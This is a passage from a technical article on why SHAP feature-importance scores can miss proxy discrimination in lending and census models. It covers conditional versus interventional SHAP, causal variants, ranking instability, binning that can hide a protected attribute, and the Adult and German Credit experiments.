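The right-hand side is demographic parity. The proof uses the fact that, in a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of *Z* is the coefficient of *Z* times the difference between *Z* and its mean, under either value function. Since *Z* varies, this value is zero for everyone only if the coefficient is zero. The score then depends only on features that are independent of *Z*, so it is independent of *Z* too. If the coefficient is not zero, a change in *Z* shifts the score, and no other feature changes with *Z* to offset the shift.

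Without independence, a zero SHAP value and parity don't imply each other. In the neighbourhood example, the protected attribute has an interventional SHAP value of zero, but there is no parity. The invented lender added 60 points for women, which gave sex a large SHAP value but produced parity by offsetting a difference in income.

Linearity matters as well. Suppose a model has two independent yes-or-no features, one of which is the protected attribute, and each is "yes" for half the population. The model outputs 1 when exactly one feature is "yes", and 0 otherwise. Half of each protected group gets a 1, so parity holds. Yet each feature has an absolute SHAP value of 0.25 for everyone, because the output depends on both together.

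An auditor could check whether a model is linear by inspecting it. Independence is harder to establish, because the protected attribute must be independent of every other column, both separately and in combination. An auditor who had established this would already have ruled out proxy features.

### A dependence that both versions miss

Conditional SHAP does not always solve the problem, even when an algorithm estimates it properly, despite what the neighbourhood example might suggest. Mougan and colleagues give a counterexample in which a feature *X* takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and the protected attribute is *Z* = *X*². People therefore fall into two equal groups, *Z* = 1 and *Z* = 4. In the simplest version, the model's score is *X*, and the model does not use *Z*.

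Interventional SHAP gives *Z* zero importance, as it does for any column the model ignores. Conditional SHAP gives it zero too. In the group *Z* = 4, the scores are −2 and 2. In the group *Z* = 1, they are −1 and 1. Both groups average 0, which is also the overall average, so learning a person's group never changes the expected score. Learning the group also adds nothing if *X* is already known.

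The score still depends on the group, because one group's scores are twice as far from zero as the other's. Now suppose a lender approves everyone with a score above 1.5:

| *X* | Group *Z* | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −2 | Refused |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Refused |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Refused |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | Approved |

The lender approves 50% of the group *Z* = 4 and nobody in the group *Z* = 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would approve half of each group. With a cut-off of −1.5, it would approve everyone in the group *Z* = 1 and half of the group *Z* = 4, which reverses the gap. The two groups' scores have the same mean but different spreads, so the cut-off determines which group, if either, is harmed.

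Conditional SHAP misses this because its value function is an average, but it would detect it if the auditor explained the decision instead of the score. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average decision is 0.25 overall, 0.50 in the group *Z* = 4, and 0 in the other group. The conditional SHAP value of *Z* is therefore +0.125 for the first group and −0.125 for the second. Interventional SHAP still gives zero, because the decision does not use *Z* either.

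Auditors often use SHAP to explain a model's score rather than the lender's final decision. By default, the SHAP package's tree explainer explains the model's raw output, which for a two-class XGBoost model is the log odds of the outcome. The lender applies its cut-off afterwards, so an audit of the raw output can show no sign of bias even when approval rates differ widely between groups.

Mougan and colleagues conclude that the SHAP values of the protected feature alone cannot prove demographic parity. Their "equal treatment inspector" instead tries to predict the protected group from the SHAP values of the other features.

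### Should an unused column get any credit?

Researchers disagree about how to score columns like *Z* in the neighbourhood example, a dispute Kumar and colleagues call the "indirect influence" debate. Some think a column the model ignores should always get zero. Others want an explanation to show that information about the column reaches the output through other columns.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue on causal grounds that an input the model doesn't use should score zero. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output and ask what would happen if someone set one input to a different value. Setting an input this way breaks its link to the other inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution. This gives the interventional value function, which Lundberg and Lee had used as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum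 consider it the right quantity, so in their view researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional value function made it worse.

One example is a model with two yes-or-no inputs that are always equal. The model returns the first input and ignores the second. Conditional SHAP gives both inputs the same credit, 0.25 in absolute size. It would give the same result if the model returned the second input and ignored the first, because the outputs on real data would be identical. If one input were sex and the other a perfect proxy for it, an auditor could not tell from these values which one the model was using. That distinction matters under a law that treats the use of sex differently from the use of a neutral criterion.

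Janzing and colleagues limit their claim to how a program's inputs affect its output. They distinguish a person's true characteristics from the values entered into the program, and they assume nothing about causes in the outside world. On this account, the zero for group in the neighbourhood example means that changing the group field would leave the score unchanged. It doesn't show what the score would have been if the person had grown up in the other group.

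In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) object to conditional SHAP on fairness grounds. In their example, a removal company's model recommends hiring all men and no women. Half of the applicants are men who are good at lifting, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women who are not. For a man who lifts well, conditional SHAP gives 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting, though the model ignores lifting. KernelSHAP gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. The conditional result makes an openly discriminatory rule look as if it depended equally on sex and lifting ability.

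This criticism is fair for that one explanation but weaker for a ranking, which averages over all applicants. For a woman in the same example, conditional SHAP gives −0.85 to sex and −0.05 to lifting. The average absolute values across all applicants are 0.17 for sex and 0.05 for lifting under conditional SHAP, compared with 0.18 and 0 under interventional SHAP, so sex ranks first with either method.

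The argument for counting indirect influence is older than SHAP. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) begin *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* with the example of redlining. If a lender's model excludes race but uses ZIP code, scrambling the race column doesn't change its decisions, so a standard audit will find that race has no influence. Removing race and ZIP code together would show their combined influence, but it would also remove whatever else ZIP code contributes to the prediction, and other columns might still carry information about race.

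Their solution is to alter the remaining data as little as possible until nobody could predict race from it. They then run the same model on the altered data and count any loss of accuracy as the influence of race. In the neighbourhood example, their procedure would reassign people until half of each group lived in *N* = 1. Neighbourhood would then carry no information about group, and both groups would average a score of 0.50, so the gap would disappear. The method needs no retraining, so an outside auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs can use it.

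Adler and colleagues alter one column at a time, and they acknowledge that this cannot guarantee the removal of all influence. In the town with two single-sex schools, neither column predicts sex on its own, so the procedure would leave both unchanged even though together they reveal it. The procedure also measures lost accuracy rather than a difference between groups, so a proxy that contributed to the outcome gap without making the model more accurate could get a low score.

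Kumar and colleagues note that conditional SHAP, like this method, credits a column for the information it carries about the others. Chen and colleagues agree that dividing credit this way may be desirable for detecting reliance on a protected class through correlated features.

### Matching the value function to the question

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice of value function depends on the purpose, and tests each function on a task that suits it. In the first test, the researchers trained a model to predict defaults using records from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when they used the interventional ranking.

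That result follows almost directly from the formula. The model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the measured log odds, so setting a feature to its mean changes the log odds by exactly the size of its interventional SHAP value. The experiment confirms that the method shows what would change an applicant's score, but the other method could not have done better in this test.

For the second task, they used gene activity data from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to select only a few features from any correlated set. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. The researcher in this case wants to learn about the biology, so the model's choice between two similar genes matters little.

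A bias audit can need both answers. An auditor needs the interventional one to find out whether the model uses the protected column. An auditor who wants to know whether the data encode the group is closer to the gene researcher's position. However, neither value function measures the outcome gap.

The same paper shows that conditional SHAP can score a feature the model never received. The researchers trained a linear model on US health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it substantial importance, though it was not an input to the model. The researchers suggest using this to find implicit dependence on a sensitive feature that a developer deliberately excluded. They mention that simpler methods, such as correlation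 analysis, can also identify stand-ins for the missing feature.

To compute a conditional SHAP value for race, an auditor needs everyone's race. With that information and the model's scores, the auditor can measure the gap more simply by comparing the groups' average scores, which doesn't require estimating how the features depend on one another. Conditional SHAP also divides credit among the features, which may help in looking for the source of the gap but isn't needed to detect the gap.

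### What each choice costs

Interventional SHAP evaluates the model on impossible combinations of features, such as "husband" with "female" in the Adult data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the third feature is always the product of the first two. If the first two are known and the third comes from a random row, it will almost certainly not equal their product. The training data included no such case, so the model's prediction may be arbitrary, but it still enters the SHAP value.

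A linear model applies the same formula to impossible inputs, so they cause few problems. More flexible models may behave unpredictably on them, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP creates. The explanations therefore made the models look fair when their real decisions were not.

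Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs but is much harder to calculate, because it needs the distribution of the missing features for every possible set of known ones. With 20 features, there are just over a million such sets. The obvious method is to average over people in the dataset who match the known values, but matches soon become scarce. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which perhaps nobody else in the data shares. Accepting similar heights helps a little, but requires a definition of similarity and still fails when many features are known.

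Analysts can instead assume that the data follow a convenient distribution, such as the normal one. This makes the calculation easy but can give badly wrong results if the assumption is false, and a column such as sex is not normally distributed. Chen and colleagues consider two other methods more promising: training a generative model to produce realistic missing values, and training a surrogate model to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs. Either way, the explanation depends on a second model, whose accuracy is hard to check because the true conditional averages are unknown outside simple artificial data.

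Conditional SHAP results also depend on which columns the auditor includes. The method can credit any column correlated with the score, but the values must still add up to the same total. In the health survey example, adding body mass index reduced the relative importance of the other features, though the model and its predictions did not change. Two auditors who include different columns could therefore report different importance for the same protected attribute. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the value functions a "catch-22".

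### Do causal variants help?

Several researchers have tried to resolve this by adding causal information, usually as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one feature to another means that the first affects the second. Interventional SHAP also has a causal interpretation, but Chen and colleagues explain that it amounts to assuming a graph with no arrows between features.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces that assumption with a causal graph. When a feature becomes known, the method treats its value as though someone had set it, so the features it affects change too. A feature that never contributes to the prediction, directly or indirectly, gets zero. Frye and colleagues proposed a different method, asymmetric Shapley values, in 2019. According to Kumar and colleagues, it can restrict the average to orders in which causes arrive before their effects.

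Applied to the neighbourhood example, these methods give the following mean absolute values:

| Method and assumption | Group | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0.20 |
| Conditional | 0.06 | 0.164 |
| Causal, group affects neighbourhood | 0.06 | 0.164 |
| Causal, a third factor affects both | 0 | 0.20 |
| Asymmetric, group arrives first | 0.12 | 0.128 |
| Asymmetric, neighbourhood arrives first | 0 | 0.20 |

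The asymmetric version with group first comes closest to what an auditor wants. Its SHAP value for group is +0.12 in one group and −0.12 in the other, and the difference of 0.24 equals the whole outcome gap. Neighbourhood gets credit only for differences among people of the same group. But this result depends entirely on the assumption that group comes first. If neighbourhood comes first, or if a third factor explains why the groups live in different places, the protected attribute's value is zero again. The data are the same in every row of the table, so nobody can tell from them which assumption is right.

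An auditor may be able to justify part of the causal graph. A person's sex or ethnicity usually precedes their job, income and address, and asymmetric Shapley values can use this partial knowledge. Kumar and colleagues still see a significant limitation in how sensitive the results are to how much the analyst claims to know. Chen and colleagues think causal variants are seldom practical because the graph is unknown in the vast majority of applications.

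Recent work has not removed the need for causal assumptions. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) aims to capture each feature's direct and indirect effects, but it starts from a graph of the features' causal effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that most of them measure association and have a causal interpretation only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and real data satisfy even more rarely. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* concludes that, without causal assumptions, an audit cannot use observational data to establish whether a model's explanations are fair.

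Using a correct graph would not fix the example with *Z* = *X*² either. Suppose the group affects how far a person's score lies from zero, and the sign is random. The average score is then 0 whether the group is set to 4 or to 1, so causal and asymmetric Shapley values for the score both give the group zero. *Null importance* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a feature is causally unimportant only if changing its value would leave the entire distribution of the outcome the same. A change in spread would therefore count even if the mean did not change.

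## How averaging and ranking hide a proxy's effect

Averaging the absolute SHAP values and sorting them discards further information, whichever value function an analyst chooses. In the neighbourhood example, neighbourhood still ranked first, so an auditor who already suspected it was a proxy could at least have seen that it mattered. In a larger dataset, the same steps can put an influential proxy far down the list.

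### Losing the direction

In the example, neighbourhood raises the scores of most people in group 0 and lowers those of most people in group 1. Its mean absolute SHAP value, which ignores the direction of the effect, is 0.20 in both groups.

It would score 0.20 even if it were not a proxy at all. Suppose a yes-or-no feature adds *b* to the score of the people who have it, who make up a share *p* of the population. In a linear model, its interventional SHAP value is *b*(1 − *p*) for them and −*bp* for everyone else. The mean absolute value is therefore

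$$p\cdot b(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot bp = 2bp(1-p)$$

This depends on the overall share of people with the feature, but not on how they divide between the groups. The outcome gap depends on exactly that: it is *b* times the difference between the two groups' shares. With *b* = 0.4 and half the population in *N* = 1, the results are:

| Group 0 living in *N* = 1 | Group 1 living in *N* = 1 | Mean absolute SHAP value | Outcome gap |
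|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, use the Adult data to show how averaging absolute contributions hides the direction of a feature's effect. They trained a random forest and used LIME to explain samples of its predictions for men and women. When they averaged absolute contributions, sex looked almost equally important for both groups. When they kept the signs, they found that the sex column mostly pushed women towards the unfavourable prediction. Averaging absolute SHAP values discards the signs in the same way.

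Keeping the signs of SHAP values helps only if the analyst averages them within each group, because positive and negative values would otherwise cancel. In the invented credit example, income averages −30 for women and +30 for men, while years in the job averages 0 for both. These signed averages show that income contributes to the gap and years in the job does not, whereas the usual ranking shows only that income has the larger effect.

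### Rare features and small groups

The formula 2*bp*(1 − *p*) is largest when half the population has the feature and falls towards zero as the feature becomes rarer. The table keeps the effect at 0.4 and changes only how common the feature is.

| Share of people with the feature | SHAP value for a person who has it | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.128 |
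| 10% | 0.36 | 0.072 |
| 3% | 0.388 | 0.023 |
| 1% | 0.396 | 0.008 |

As the feature becomes rarer, its SHAP value rises for the people who have it, but its average falls because there are so few of them. When 3% of people have it, it ranks below a feature that half the population has, even though its effect on the score is eight times as large. The more common feature changes the score by only 0.05, but its SHAP value averages 0.025.

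Only about 0.5% of the people in the Adult data worked in private household service, one of the proxies for sex that Sharma's test flagged. If a linear model subtracted 0.4 from each of their scores, the feature's mean absolute SHAP value would be about 0.004.

The same arithmetic applies to a protected column that the model uses directly. If a model lowers the score of every member of a minority by 0.4, and that minority makes up 3% of applicants, the column's mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.023. A fixed cut-off for "negligible" importance therefore protects small groups less than large ones. With a cut-off of 0.05, a model could lower scores by up to 0.10 for a group that is half the population, or by up to 0.86 for a group that is 3% of it, without the column exceeding the cut-off.

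The average also depends on whose predictions the analyst includes. If the minority were 30% of applicants in one city, the column's average in an audit of that city alone would be 0.168, although the model's prediction for each applicant would be the same.

### Features that matter in only one subgroup

In models more flexible than those above, a feature can matter a great deal for some people and hardly at all for others. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2023) gives an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which bright students in a minority group go into mathematics and bright students in the majority go into finance. If the minority is small, a model can find most of the bright students by looking for those who study finance, but it misses the bright students in the minority. Mathematics may appear unimportant over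 the whole population.

Chang and colleagues designed a search for such cases. For each feature, they looked for the subgroup in which the feature's average importance differs most from its average over the whole dataset. Subgroups can combine several protected traits, so there are too many to check one at a time. The researchers instead used an optimisation algorithm to search for subgroups within a chosen size range, then measured the differences on data the search had not used. The table gives some of the SHAP results from COMPAS and Folktables, a set of US census data.

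| Data and prediction | Feature | Average, everyone | Average, subgroup | Size of subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending within two years | Age | 0.012 | 0.41 | 4% |
| COMPAS, risk score | Age | 0.06 | 2.35 | 7% |
| Folktables | Education | 0.023 | 0.15 | 3% |

These averages are taken over signed values, so the contrast between them is less striking than it looks. Large positive and negative values may cancel to give an overall average near zero, and the feature might still rank high on absolute values. Cancellation cannot explain the subgroup averages, because a mean absolute value is never smaller than the size of the signed mean. A small subgroup also adds little to the overall average. One that makes up 4% of the data and averages 0.41 adds only about 0.016.

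Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in importance does not prove that a model is unfair. In the first COMPAS subgroup, which the search defined mainly by Asian-American race, the model predicted reoffending 37 percentage points more often than in the data as a whole, and its false positive rate was 40 points higher. But in other subgroups, some standard fairness measures were better than for the whole dataset. A large difference is therefore a reason to look more closely at a subgroup.

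Splitting the ranking by sex and then separately by race would not always reveal the largest differences. In about half of the comparisons, the search found a larger difference when it combined traits than when it used one at a time. One subgroup, about 9% of the COMPAS training data, consisted largely of Native American and African American men. The number of prior offences mattered much more to the model's predictions for them than it did overall. When the researchers trained a separate model for this subgroup, accuracy rose by 7% and the false positive rate fell by 7.5%.

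### Dividing credit among similar columns

A proxy can also rank low because it shares its credit with similar columns. Kumar and colleagues give the simplest case, a dataset with two features, *A* and *B*, and a third, *C*, that is an exact copy of *B*. Under conditional SHAP, whichever copy comes second in an ordering of the features adds no information and gets no credit in that ordering.

The three features can arrive in six orders, and *B* arrives before *C* in three of them. In two of these, *B* is the first feature of all, and in the other it follows *A*. Each copy therefore gets

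$$\phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13\bigl[v(B)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac16\bigl[v(A,B)-v(A)\bigr]$$

Without *C*, both fractions would be ½. The copy also changes the credit of *A*, which now arrives first in only a third of the orders instead of half:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\bigl[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac23\bigl[v(A,B)-v(B)\bigr]$$

In the neighbourhood example, learning the group changes the expected score by 0.12 if the neighbourhood is still unknown, and by nothing otherwise. Adding a second neighbourhood column therefore reduces the group's conditional SHAP value from 0.06 to 0.04, and with four neighbourhood columns it would be 0.024. The average for each neighbourhood column also falls, from 0.164 with one column to 0.088 with two. The scores and the outcome gap of 0.24 stay the same.

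Kumar and colleagues point out that the same division would occur if *B* were a sensitive feature and *C* a neutral one that matched it perfectly.

Under interventional SHAP, the division depends on how the model itself uses the columns. Suppose the lender records where applicants live in four nearly identical ways: their district, their nearest branch, their telephone area code and their local school. Ridge regression spreads weight evenly over identical columns, so it would replace the single effect of 0.4 with four effects of about 0.1. Each column then has a mean absolute SHAP value of 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Suppose the model also adds 0.16 for having a savings account, which half of each group has. The two rankings are:

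| Rank | One neighbourhood column | Four near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neighbourhood, 0.20 | Savings account, 0.08 |
| 2 | Savings account, 0.08 | District, 0.05 |
| 3 | | Nearest branch, 0.05 |
| 4 | | Area code, 0.05 |
| 5 | | Local school, 0.05 |

The savings account now ranks first, even though it contributes nothing to the outcome gap of about 0.24, which still comes from where people live. If the model had ten such features, none of the four location columns would make the top ten, which is the list LimeOut checks for sensitive features.

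An analyst can recover the original score of about 0.20 by adding each person's four location values before dropping the signs. But the analyst has to know which columns belong together, and in real data the overlaps are rarely so obvious.

Cickovic and Serafino, two members of the Bank of England's staff, tested how reliable rankings are when many features are mildly correlated. *Explainability in machine learning*, their June 2026 post on the Bank's staff blog, describes a simulation with two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, where the median absolute correlation between pairs was about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data. They made the outcome a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so they knew each feature's true weight.

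They fitted four types of model to each dataset, ranked the features with SHAP and three other explanation methods, and repeated everything 500 times. They compared each ranking with the true order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The results were close to 1 with independent features, but with correlated features the medians were typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped out of the top ten, while features with little or no true weight moved up.

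This comparison combines two kinds of error. The model may learn different weights from those that generated the data, or the explanation may misrepresent what the model learned. The results therefore do not show that SHAP describes the fitted models wrongly. But this distinction hardly matters when using a ranking to draw conclusions about the data, because either error can give a feature the wrong rank.

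Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features under headings such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one importance score per group. They concede that with many correlated variables, defining sensible groups can be a research task in itself. Grouping the four location columns would return location to the top of the list, but it would not show that location is related to a protected group.

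### Rankings that change on retraining

Ridge regression divides credit evenly, but many other training methods do not. Gradient boosting, a common choice for tabular data, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. If two features carry nearly the same information and the first trees use one of them, later trees have little to gain from using the other. A different random seed may change which feature is used first.

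Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can avoid this problem entirely. They define three desirable properties:

- A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable if it stays the same whichever of the retrained models the analyst looks at.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

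The proof assumes only that, among the models training can produce, at least one gives feature *j* more importance than feature *k* and at least one does the opposite. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say *j* above *k*. If the ranking is also stable, it must keep that order for every model. But a faithful ranking must put *k* above *j* for the models that give *k* more importance, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful. The researchers checked the proof by computer.

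The proof shows that such reversals are unavoidable under its assumption, but not how common they are. To measure this, the researchers created 20 artificial features in four groups of five, with features correlated within each group but not between groups. They trained gradient-boosted models with 50 random seeds and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value. At a correlation of 0.9, two models disagreed about the order of a pair from the same group 48% of the time, compared with 50% if the order were random. For pairs from different groups, the rate was below 2%.

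The order of two strongly correlated features is unstable only if they are also nearly equal in importance. In a dataset on breast tumours, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance reversed order in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, reversed in only 2%. In a set of 32,581 loans, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age contributed about three times as much.

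It is less clear how close two features must be in importance for their ranking to reverse. In one experiment, with a correlation of 0.9, pairs still reversed 40% of the time when their true effects were 1.25 and 0.75. In another with the same correlation, the reversals stopped once the effects were 1.1 and 0.9.

Some of the measured instability also comes from the test data. In the main experiments, each new seed changed both the model and the people whose SHAP values the researchers averaged. For the breast tumour data, 162 of the 435 feature pairs were unstable, meaning their order reversed more than 10% of the time. When the researchers kept the test set fixed, the number fell to 102. And when they turned off the random sampling of rows and columns during training, all 50 models gave identical rankings.

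To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, this time with fixed test data. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features was unstable. Because one unstable pair was enough for a dataset to count, this does not mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. In a separate test on 11 datasets, 10 of the 91 pairs in the Adult data were unstable, as were 47 of the 190 pairs in German Credit, a set of loan records.

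The researchers call 68% a conservative lower bound, since 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. But small samples can also produce false alarms. The researchers calculate that a pair whose less common order appears in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of passing the threshold. If a dataset had ten such pairs, all independent, the chance of at least one passing would be over 50%. This may partly explain why 93% of datasets with 20 or more features were counted as unstable, compared with 35% of those with fewer.

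### What instability means for an audit

Caraker and colleagues apply their result to fairness audits. Suppose an auditor examines one trained model and flags a proxy if it ranks above a particular neutral feature. If the two features are strongly correlated and nearly equal in importance, the auditor will flag the proxy about half the time. Two auditors who examine separately trained models will disagree about half the time. In the researchers' example, a ZIP code might rank third in one model and eighth in another, while income moves the opposite way.

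Their summary calls such audits "provably unreliable under collinearity", that is, when features are strongly correlated. This claim is broader than the theorem, which also requires the features to have nearly equal importance. The loan data with the stable ranking show why this condition matters.

The theorem also concerns rankings across retrained models. A lender usually has one model in use, and Caraker and colleagues accept that its ranking is reproducible. If ZIP code ranks eighth in that model, the model may rely on it less than another version would, but that doesn't make its decisions any more equal. Suppose two columns both record neighbourhood. One model gives them effects of 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.3. The columns swap places in the ranking, but every applicant gets the same score from both models, and the outcome gap is 0.24 either way. A feature that closely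 tracks a proxy will usually be a proxy too, so which of them ranks higher matters little to the audit.

This can matter to applicants, because US lenders must tell people they refuse the main reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income and trained 25 models. For 43% of the refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model the lender used.

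To address this, the researchers train many models and average each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them. Random differences between similar features then tend to even out, and the analyst reports a tie if the remaining difference is too small to trust. The resulting ranking is more stable but less complete. In the artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced reversals within groups to below 1% in one experiment and to between 3% and 4% in another.

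Real data can require many more models. For the least stable pair in the breast tumour data, the reversal rate was still 30% with 25 models. It reached zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so there may have been no second set to compare them with. Their formula suggests that this pair needs about 120. An outside auditor who cannot retrain the lender's model cannot use the method.

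Averaging over many models can also divide credit among correlated columns. Lasso, a regression method that tends to select one column from a correlated set, might choose any of the four location columns. In any single model, the chosen column would have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.20 and rank first. If each column were chosen equally often, averaging over many models would give each of them 0.05 and rank them all below the savings account. The averaged ranking would be stable, but it would hide how important location was in each model. It also wouldn't show that location is a proxy for the protected group, because the calculation doesn't use the link between them.

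### Binning and recoding

Before training or explaining a model, analysts often simplify the data, for example by sorting ages into bands or combining small racial categories. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used US census data on income and public health insurance to test how such choices affect SHAP scores.

In their first set of experiments, the researchers changed the data and trained a new model each time. With fewer age bands, age was less important on average, and for some people its rank moved by as much as 20 places. The income data had only eight features, but the rankings could be longer because the researchers split features such as occupation and race into a separate yes-or-no column for each category.

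These lower scores may describe the new models correctly, since a model that receives only broad age bands has less information about age. But the ranking doesn't show whether the model now gets the missing information from other columns. Suppose a linear model takes 0.4 from the scores of a minority that is 10% of the population, which gives race an importance of 0.072. The lender then combines this minority with another group, which is 40% of the population and has no penalty, and retrains the model. If no other column reveals who belongs to the minority, the new model can at best take 0.08 from everyone in the combined category, and the importance of race falls to 0.04. If another column does reveal it, such as address, the model can take the rest of the penalty from the minority through that column, so the minority may be no better off even though race has become less important.

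In the second set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only the data they used to explain it. For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature, with an absolute SHAP value of 0.99. After the researchers sorted ages into 12 equal bands and replaced each person's age with the median for their band, the value fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place.

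Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 per year of age and the average applicant is 45. For a 22-year-old, the SHAP value of age is −0.46. If the analyst puts everyone under 50 in one band and uses the band's median age of 38, the value becomes −0.14, which is correct for a 38-year-old but not for the 22-year-old the lender assessed.

A company could choose age bands or race categories deliberately to hide its use of a protected attribute. Hwang and colleagues used an optimisation method to find age bands that lowered the rank of age as far as possible, and this generally worked better than using equal bands. For race, combining categories was enough. In the health insurance data, putting White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another brought the importance of race close to zero.

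They also checked whether the altered explanations still matched the model's original decisions. For the combined racial categories, at least 98% matched. For age, the figure ranged from about 89% with two age bands to 97% with seven. But an explanation passed this check if its SHAP values gave the same yes-or-no decision, even if they added up to a different score.

An auditor may be able to detect when someone has changed the data only for the explanation. By the efficiency property, the SHAP values and the average prediction should add up to the score the applicant actually received. After such a change, the totals will usually be wrong for at least some applicants. To check this, the auditor needs the original scores as well as the prepared data. The check will not reveal bands or categories that the lender also used to train the model, because those totals will be correct. Hwang and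 colleagues recommend that audits also cover how a company prepares its data.

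## The German Credit and Adult experiment

Grau and colleagues designed an experiment to show that auditors should not use feature importance to rule out bias in a dataset. They trained models on the Adult census data and the German Credit loan records, then tried to measure the bias that SHAP misses. Their tables support the argument well in one case, sex in the Adult data. Their measure of the hidden bias is much weaker evidence, because a feature can score high for reasons unrelated to anyone's disadvantage.

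### The design

For each dataset, the researchers trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They used 70% of the records for training and 20% to choose settings such as the number of trees, then retrained the forest on both parts and tested it on the remaining 10%. The forest predicts probabilities, so an average SHAP value of 0.014 means a feature moves the prediction by 1.4 percentage points on average.

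They also measured how strongly each pair of columns was associated, on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the absolute correlation for two numeric columns and Cramér's V for two categorical columns. If one column was numeric and the other categorical, they first grouped the numbers with a clustering algorithm and then calculated Cramér's V.

In the last step, they fed the SHAP values of individual people into a network built from these associations to get a bias score for each protected attribute.

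### Importance and association in the two datasets

The table gives the results for Adult, where the forest predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Rank | Feature | Average SHAP value | Association with sex | Association with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marital status | 0.066 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 2 | Relationship | 0.055 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Capital gain | 0.046 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
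| 4 | Occupation | 0.040 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 5 | Age | 0.039 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 6 | Education (as a number) | 0.037 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 7= | Education (as a category) | 0.026 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 7= | Hours per week | 0.026 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 9 | Sex | 0.014 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 10 | Capital loss | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 11 | Work class | 0.011 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 12 | Census weight ("fnlwgt") | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
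| 13 | Race | 0.004 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 14 | Native country | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.41 |

Sex ranks ninth and accounts for less than 4% of the total importance, so an auditor who looked only at its score would probably pass the model. But the three features most strongly associated with sex rank first, second and fourth. Together they account for about 41% of the total, or 48% if weekly working hours are included.

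Race ranks 13th, below a column whose precise meaning is unclear, and native country, the only feature strongly associated with race, ranks last. The table therefore shows no comparable sign of racial bias. The model could still be biased, because several weakly associated columns could reveal race in combination.

The German Credit results are also less striking. This table shows some of the 20 features.

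| Rank | Feature | Average SHAP value | Association with age | Association with sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checking account | 0.093 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 2 | Duration of loan | 0.035 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 8= | Housing | 0.017 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 10 | Sex | 0.015 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 11 | Age | 0.013 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 12 | Time in current job | 0.012 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 15= | Time at current address | 0.009 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
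| 19= | Number of dependants | 0.003 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 19= | Foreign worker | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

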